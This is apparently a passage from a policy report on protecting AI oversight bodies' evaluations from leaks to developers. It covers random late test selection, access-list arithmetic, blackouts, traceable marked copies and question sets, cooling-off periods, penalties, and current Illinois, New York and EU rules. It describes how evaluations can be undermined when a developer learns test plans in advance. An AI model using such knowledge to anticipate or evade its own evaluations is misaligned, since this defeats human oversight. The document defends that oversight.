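A day's notice with Amazon's report attached might have avoided some of this. Anthropic's engineers could have tried to reproduce the jailbreak and block it, and independent experts could have judged how serious it was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions people ask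 when defending their own software. Anthropic could also have used the time to look for a way to keep serving American customers.

The argument for acting quickly is that attackers could have used the jailbreak during any period of notice. This argument is strong only if the officials, rather than Moussouris, were right about the danger. Evasion by Anthropic was less of a concern. It controlled access to both models and could switch them off whenever an order arrived, so advance notice would not have helped it put them beyond the government's reach. A developer about to publish its model's weights could have used the notice to do so before the order arrived.

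Anthropic might have used advance notice to challenge the order in court. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress hadn't written the export laws for publicly accessible AI systems. An official who expected to lose in court might therefore prefer to give no notice. But a court challenge is a lawful way to test an order, so avoiding one is a poor reason for secrecy.

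When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If both happen, the next such dispute could take place before customers depend on the model, and the two sides would at least have agreed terms for describing what they disagree about.

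## Safeguards for AI oversight bodies

An AI oversight body can use most of the safeguards that central banks, audit regulators and courts have against leaks, but it has to adapt them. It usually needs the developer's help to test a model and often works on the developer's servers.

Suppose a government institute has six weeks to review a new model before its release. It has listed ten areas of risk, from biological weapons to cyberattacks, but has enough staff to test only two thoroughly. A panel will then decide whether to delay the release. An informant could tell the developer which two areas the institute has chosen, what questions it will ask, how the panel is leaning, or what the panel has decided. No single safeguard covers all of these leaks.

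### Choosing the tests at the last moment

The institute can keep its choice of areas from leaking early by waiting until testing begins to choose them. At the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, an employee could read out what seemed to be the whole year's inspection list in early February. If the institute draws two areas by lot on the first morning of testing, an informant has nothing to pass on beforehand, and the developer has hours to respond instead of weeks.

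The institute could number the areas in advance and choose among them using that morning's public lottery result, so that its staff couldn't steer the tests away from a favoured developer's weak point. The areas don't all need the same odds. In the Indian factory experiment, inspectors using their own judgement were better at finding extreme polluters, so the institute might give biology a higher chance of being chosen if the developer's last model did badly there.

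The main drawback is the extra preparation. The institute needs all ten sets of tests ready so that it can test any two areas. If each set takes a specialist four weeks to write, preparing ten instead of two takes an extra 32 weeks of work. Much of that work isn't wasted, because the institute can keep the unused tests for the next review. The EU's AI Office is also legally required to state the purpose of an evaluation when it requests access to a model, so it could use a late draw only if the law let it state a broad purpose and choose the particular tests afterwards.

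This safeguard has better evidence than most, because Burnat and Davidson's simulations and the early visit to Ranbaxy both showed how much hiding the schedule can reveal. But nobody has compared late and early draws in practice, and drawing late doesn't protect the questions themselves.

The same method works for records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of whole AI companies, recommends randomly sampling a company's logs as one way to detect withheld information. A developer can't easily alter the relevant logs in advance if it doesn't know which days the auditor will ask for.

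### Thirty readers or eight

Some institutes can't draw their tests so late. If they have to hire specialists or book computers, they may need to fix the two areas at the start of the six weeks and write them down.

If thirty people can read that plan and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it to the developer, the chance of at least one leak is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30). With eight readers, it is about 8%.

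In the earlier example of a company with ten duties and an inspector who checks two, the company stopped complying once the chance of a leak passed 20%. If the same costs and fines applied here, thirty readers would raise the institute's chance of a leak above that threshold, while eight would keep it well below. The institute could have at most 22 readers and stay under 20%. An institute that cannot fine anyone has no such threshold, because its tests may give the developer little reason to comply even when nothing leaks.

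The calculation assumes that readers decide independently whether to leak, but the same event may tempt several of them at once. Suppose that nobody has any reason to leak in nine reviews out of ten, but in the tenth a great deal of money depends on the result and each reader has a 10% chance of leaking. The average is still 1% per reader, and the average chance of a leak per review is about 10% with thirty readers and 6% with eight. In the tenth review, though, the chance is 96% with thirty readers and 57% with eight, and a developer that knows how much is at stake will act on those figures.

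Some readers are also more likely to leak than others. If one of the eight hopes to work for the developer and has a 20% chance of leaking, the chance that someone on the list leaks is 25%, almost as high as for thirty ordinary readers. Such a person may well be on the list, because the specialists who most need to see a test plan are often the ones developers most want to hire. A short list also gives no protection if somebody saves the plan in a folder that the whole institute can open.

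A log of who opened the plan would help detect improper access, provided somebody reads it. The PCAOB employee who opened KPMG's list no longer worked on KPMG, so a daily check of the log could have exposed him. A log would not reveal that an inspector with authorized access had described the list to a friend.

The EU already restricts some information to very few people. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to support the AI Office. When the panel requests information from a developer, only the expert leading the task and the contributors, of whom there are normally two, may see the answer. If each person independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 3% with three people and 45% with all 60. But the panel needs a majority vote to send the AI Office a formal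 alert about a model, so dozens of experts may know that an alert is coming.

Short access lists make mistakes harder to catch. For example, a virologist who isn't on the list can't point out that a biology test is out of date. The institute could show her the questions without telling her which model will be tested or when. The arithmetic shows why shorter lists should reduce leaks, but nobody knows how often evaluators' staff leak, so the 1% figure is an assumption.

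### From the vote to the announcement

Once the panel has voted, everyone who knows the result can leak it. Suppose eight people know it, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, spread evenly over the ten working days before the announcement. The chance of a leak is then about 8%. If the institute announces the result after one working day instead, the chance is below 1%. The Federal Reserve applied the same logic in 1927 when it began publishing figures on brokers' loans sooner.

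In a release review, the staff can draft both an approval and a restriction before the panel meets, so a lawyer who sees either draft learns nothing about the result. The panel can then vote in the afternoon and send its order that evening. These precautions matter most when the developer could publish the model's weights as soon as it heard about a restriction.

If the institute hurries, it loses its last chance to catch errors. It can do the legal checks and consult other governments before the vote, but then more people will know that a vote is near. OpenAI's directors made a decision in secret without preparing for what would follow, and it went badly.

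A shorter interval between the panel's decision and its announcement almost certainly reduces leaks of the final decision. It does not prevent leaks about the panel's leanings in the preceding weeks, which are more useful to a lobbyist.

### Contact with the developer during a review

Federal Reserve officials stop discussing monetary policy with outsiders before each meeting. An AI institute's testers can't cut off all contact with the developer, because they may need one of its engineers when their access to the model fails. The institute can instead forbid them to discuss the tests, the timing of the decision or anyone's views about the model. Necessary technical questions can go through a shared mailbox or a recorded call with two of the institute's staff present.

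A blackout can itself reveal information. The Fed's meeting dates are public, so nobody learns anything when officials stop talking. If the institute stopped talking to developers ten days before each vote, a developer could infer when the vote would be. The blackout should therefore start with an event the developer already knows about, such as its submission of the model, and last until the announcement. A developer that submitted a model every nine weeks would then be in a blackout for six weeks out of nine. That is tolerable only if the blackout applies just to the people working on the review, so that their colleagues can still meet the company.

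Recorded questions can also reveal the testing plan. If the testers ask only for the developer's biology records, the developer can guess what they will test. The testers could instead ask for records in all ten areas and read only the ones they need.

Von Knebel's policy brief *Bridging the Expertise Gap* recommends that regulators disclose all substantive meetings with the companies they oversee, including the topics. An institute that did this during a review would reveal its concerns to every developer as they arose. It could instead publish the list of meetings just after the decision, when outsiders could still use it to check who had met with whom.

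Blackouts help honest staff but don't stop determined informants, as the leaks during the European Central Bank's quiet period showed. A recorded channel won't stop them either, but it would give investigators evidence besides people's memories.

The institute can also separate the staff who deal with a developer every day from the panel that makes decisions about it. Staff who talk to the same engineers for weeks may become friends with them and not notice how much they let slip, but they can't reveal how the panel is leaning if they don't know. Panel members would meet the developer only at formal hearings, as jurors see the parties only in court.

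*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar practice from company mergers, in which a "clean team" sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. It mentions clean teams as a way to protect developers' secrets, but an institute could also use them to protect its own. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies tier access to their most advanced systems according to what each person needs, and that they have an Internal Deployment Team as well as the overseeing board.

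Under the American framework for testing models before release, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models count as "covered" and decides whether a particular model meets it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. The centres don't depend on developers for money because their agreements restrict outside work. The proposal is meant to catch errors rather than leaks, and every centre that joined would add people to the access list.

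Separation makes the panel depend on written reports, which may leave out a tester's vague suspicion about a model. Panel members can question the testers in person if they are careful not to reveal their own views. A team of five is probably too small to divide this way. The case for separation relies on analogies with courts and mergers, since nobody seems to have measured its effect on leaks.

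### Job talks and cooling-off periods

Two of the people who leaked PCAOB lists to KPMG wanted jobs there. An AI institute could require its staff to report any conversation about a job with a developer within one working day, and then remove their access to anything concerning that developer. The rule should also cover conversations their spouses have about jobs with a developer. It would cause little disruption except when the institute's only expert on biological weapons has to stand aside, but it relies on staff to report honestly, and the people who leaked to KPMG were not honest.

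A cooling-off period is the time staff must wait before joining a company they oversaw. It makes a job there less tempting as a reward and gives what they know time to go out of date. Von Knebel suggests at least two years. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing organisations and the companies they audit, but does not specify a length.

Research on whether the hope of an industry job makes regulators lenient is inconclusive. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office, but also studies finding that companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. These findings are about leniency and may not apply to leaks, since a company could sensibly want to hire a tough inspector and still pay extra for one who brought the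 inspection list.

### Marked copies

If every reader's copy of a document is worded slightly differently, investigators can trace a leaked copy to the reader it was given to. Five sentences with two possible wordings each are enough to give 32 people different copies (2⁵ = 32). A developer that obtained two copies could compare them to find some of the sentences that vary, and an informant can avoid passing on any of the distinctive wording by summarising the document over the phone.

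Leakers find it harder to avoid detection when copies of a document differ in content. An oversight institute could give each of eight readers a different provisional test date and see which date the developer prepared for. But at least seven readers would be working from false information, and they might stop trusting the institute's documents once they found out.

An institute that tests AI models can trace leaked questions without lying to anyone. Suppose it writes 400 questions of similar difficulty and shows each of eight specialists a different 50. A model that can answer half the questions will typically score within about 7 percentage points of 50% on each set. If it scores 80% on one specialist's set and about 50% on the other seven, that set has very probably leaked. This works only the first time the institute runs the questions, because afterwards the developer could have copied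 them from its own servers. Even if the set did leak, the specialist might be innocent, since someone could have stolen the file from her computer.

Marks are useful mainly after somebody has noticed a leak. They may also deter people who know about them, but there seems to be no good evidence of how much.

### Telling every developer the same thing

Some developers learn about an oversight body's plans lawfully while others hear nothing, as happened with the White House's testing framework. A rule of equal disclosure would require an institute that explained its standards or procedures to one developer to give the same explanation to every developer at the same time, and preferably to the public. This wouldn't prevent leaks, but it would make them less valuable. If one company obtained a draft of the institute's reporting rules, the institute could publish the draft that day and remove most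 of the company's head start.

The rule can't cover everything, because the institute's findings about one model may include trade secrets or a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed. If test questions leak to one developer, the institute should withdraw them rather than publish them, because publishing them would let every other developer train on them too.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers a reasonable starting point. It recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and publish at least the purpose, method and limitations of a test, the model's settings and any conflicts of interest. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British testing institute, evaluators could still withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological hazards and methods for getting round safeguards. One reason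 is to keep the tests out of models' training data.

### Penalties for leaking a plan

A law modelled on England's jury rules could forbid people to disclose, seek or knowingly use an oversight body's unannounced tests, votes or decisions. This could avoid the question of whether such information counts as property, which undid the KPMG convictions. The law should also require a developer that receives such information to report it, since the PCAOB learned of its leak only when KPMG came forward.

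The fine has to be large enough for an AI company to care about. The Illinois AI law of 2026, which doesn't deal with leaks of this kind, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers the law covers, all of which have revenues above $500 million. An institute without legal powers could use its testing agreements to require a developer caught using a leaked plan to pay for new tests and let the institute publish an account of what happened.

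Bank and audit regulators have collected large fines from firms that used the regulators' confidential information, so such penalties are workable. It is less certain that they deter leaks, because a company that expects never to be caught has no reason to fear even a large fine.

### What current rules require

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add one in New York. At the federal level, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a plan for CAISI to license private auditors. The table compares these measures with the EU's rules for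 its scientific panel and for outside experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

| | Conflicts of interest | Later jobs with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other. Payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must disclose conflicts. | No rule in the section on audits |
| New York bill | Similar limits on financial stakes and payment. From 2029, developers must use accredited auditors. | The regulator could bar auditors' staff from joining developers for a time |
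| Federal discussion draft | CAISI could revoke a licence for material failures of independence. | None in the summary |
| EU scientific panel | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence during the two-year term. Experts' declarations of interest are public and cover close family. | No restriction after the term |
| EU outside experts | The Commission considers contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. | No restriction after the appointment |

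Government staff must also follow general ethics rules. For instance, US federal employees may not work on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. Private auditors aren't federal employees, so the gap in the last column is more serious for them.

A European Commission regulation from July 2026 requires outside lawyers and experts who see the Commission's unredacted file on a developer's behalf to tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. The regulation sets no similar duty for the outside experts who tested the model. They must keep what they learned confidential, but they could join the developer the month after their appointment ended.

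The rules on confidentiality mostly protect the developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a developer may restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. State officials must limit access to developers' reports on the internal use of their models to people with a specific need to know. The audit section does not stop auditors from telling the developer in advance what they will examine. Auditors who read files in the developer's office may reveal this anyway, because the developer can see which files they request. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. The Commission can partly prevent such observation by making a developer switch off its logging, but the Illinois auditors have no such power.

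Neither the Illinois audit section nor the EU rules on outside experts set a blackout period, require a record of informal contact or specify how late an evaluator should choose its tests. Such rules may still come, as the European Commission has sought experts' help to develop independence requirements for the external evaluators that developers use under the EU's code of practice.

An auditor who depends on a developer for money also has a reason to warn it about difficult tests. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields often consider an audit firm's independence threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would exceed both thresholds,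 since each client would provide 20%.

Several proposals try to weaken this dependence. A Virginia General Assembly (2026) bill would require licensed verifiers to report their funding sources. The Federation of American Scientists proposes funding audits through an opt-in industry fee and having a clearinghouse choose the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer's risks would lose its own money. This would give the insurer less reason than a hired auditor to warn the developer about a test, though the insurer's staff could still leak for personal reasons.

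### Objections to more secrecy

Secrecy that keeps tests from developers can also protect officials from embarrassment. If an oversight body never explained its decisions, the public couldn't tell whether it had approved a model on good evidence or under pressure from a minister. An employee who saw a colleague's warning disappear from a report might break the law by telling anyone, and the body could identify her if she shared a copy marked to trace leaks.

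Most of the secrecy should have a time limit, and staff should have somewhere to report wrongdoing. Once it has announced its decision, the institute could publish the areas it tested, its reasons and its record of contacts, and keep only reusable test questions and dangerous details secret. The penalties for leaks should exempt reports to an independent inspector or the legislature, and only that inspector should hold the key to the marked copies. Illinois law and the federal draft protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but auditors' staff may need protection too. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends that professional associations for AI auditors set up clear processes for complaints and whistleblowing. An inspector may still ignore a serious report, so there is a case for letting a court excuse an official who went to the press in the public interest.

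Developers can fairly argue that they are entitled to notice and a hearing before a decision that could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. An oversight body can give them both without disclosing its tests in advance. In the release review, the institute could finish testing, save the results and then show the developer the evidence before the panel votes. The developer could still challenge the method or explain a result, but it would be too late to influence the tests.

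This doesn't work if the developer could use the notice to publish the model's weights. The institute would then need a temporary order, similar to the EU's interim measures, with a hearing soon afterwards and an expiry date in case the evidence turns out to be weak.

Another objection is that most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an institute that kept its distance from all of these companies would write poor tests, and preventing leaks would not make the tests better. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, treats some industry participation as desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge. Most of the 17 policy experts interviewed for the paper did not think that companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024, although many were worried about how much influence the companies had.

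The institute can still learn from companies without telling them its plans. Developers' engineers could criticise its general methods or questions it no longer uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that people who have recently left a frontier company could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, instead of leading it. A former company biologist could write questions for the institute without knowing which model they would be used to test. She might guess, because the field is so small, but a guess would be less useful to a developer than definite information.

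The shortage of experts also limits how quickly governments can demand independent audits. The technology trade association NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards or certified auditors. These gaps are a reason to train auditors and agree on standards before 2028, but they do little to justify letting the few existing auditors share their plans with developers.

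Cooling-off periods worsen the shortage of specialists, as von Knebel acknowledges. Suppose a specialist could earn $600,000 a year at a developer and $200,000 elsewhere. A two-year ban on working for developers after she leaves the institute would cost her $800,000, and she might reasonably decide not to join it.

The institute could shorten the ban to six months and pay departing staff their salaries during it. Six months is long enough for most of what a departing tester knows to lose its value, if the institute replaces its test questions every six months and has announced its pending decisions by then. Paying five specialists with annual salaries of $200,000 for half a year would cost $500,000, or 5% of CAISI's current $10 million budget. The federal discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale, which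 would make it easier to recruit staff and fund their paid leave. A former tester would still know the institute's general methods after six months, but the institute should be publishing those already.
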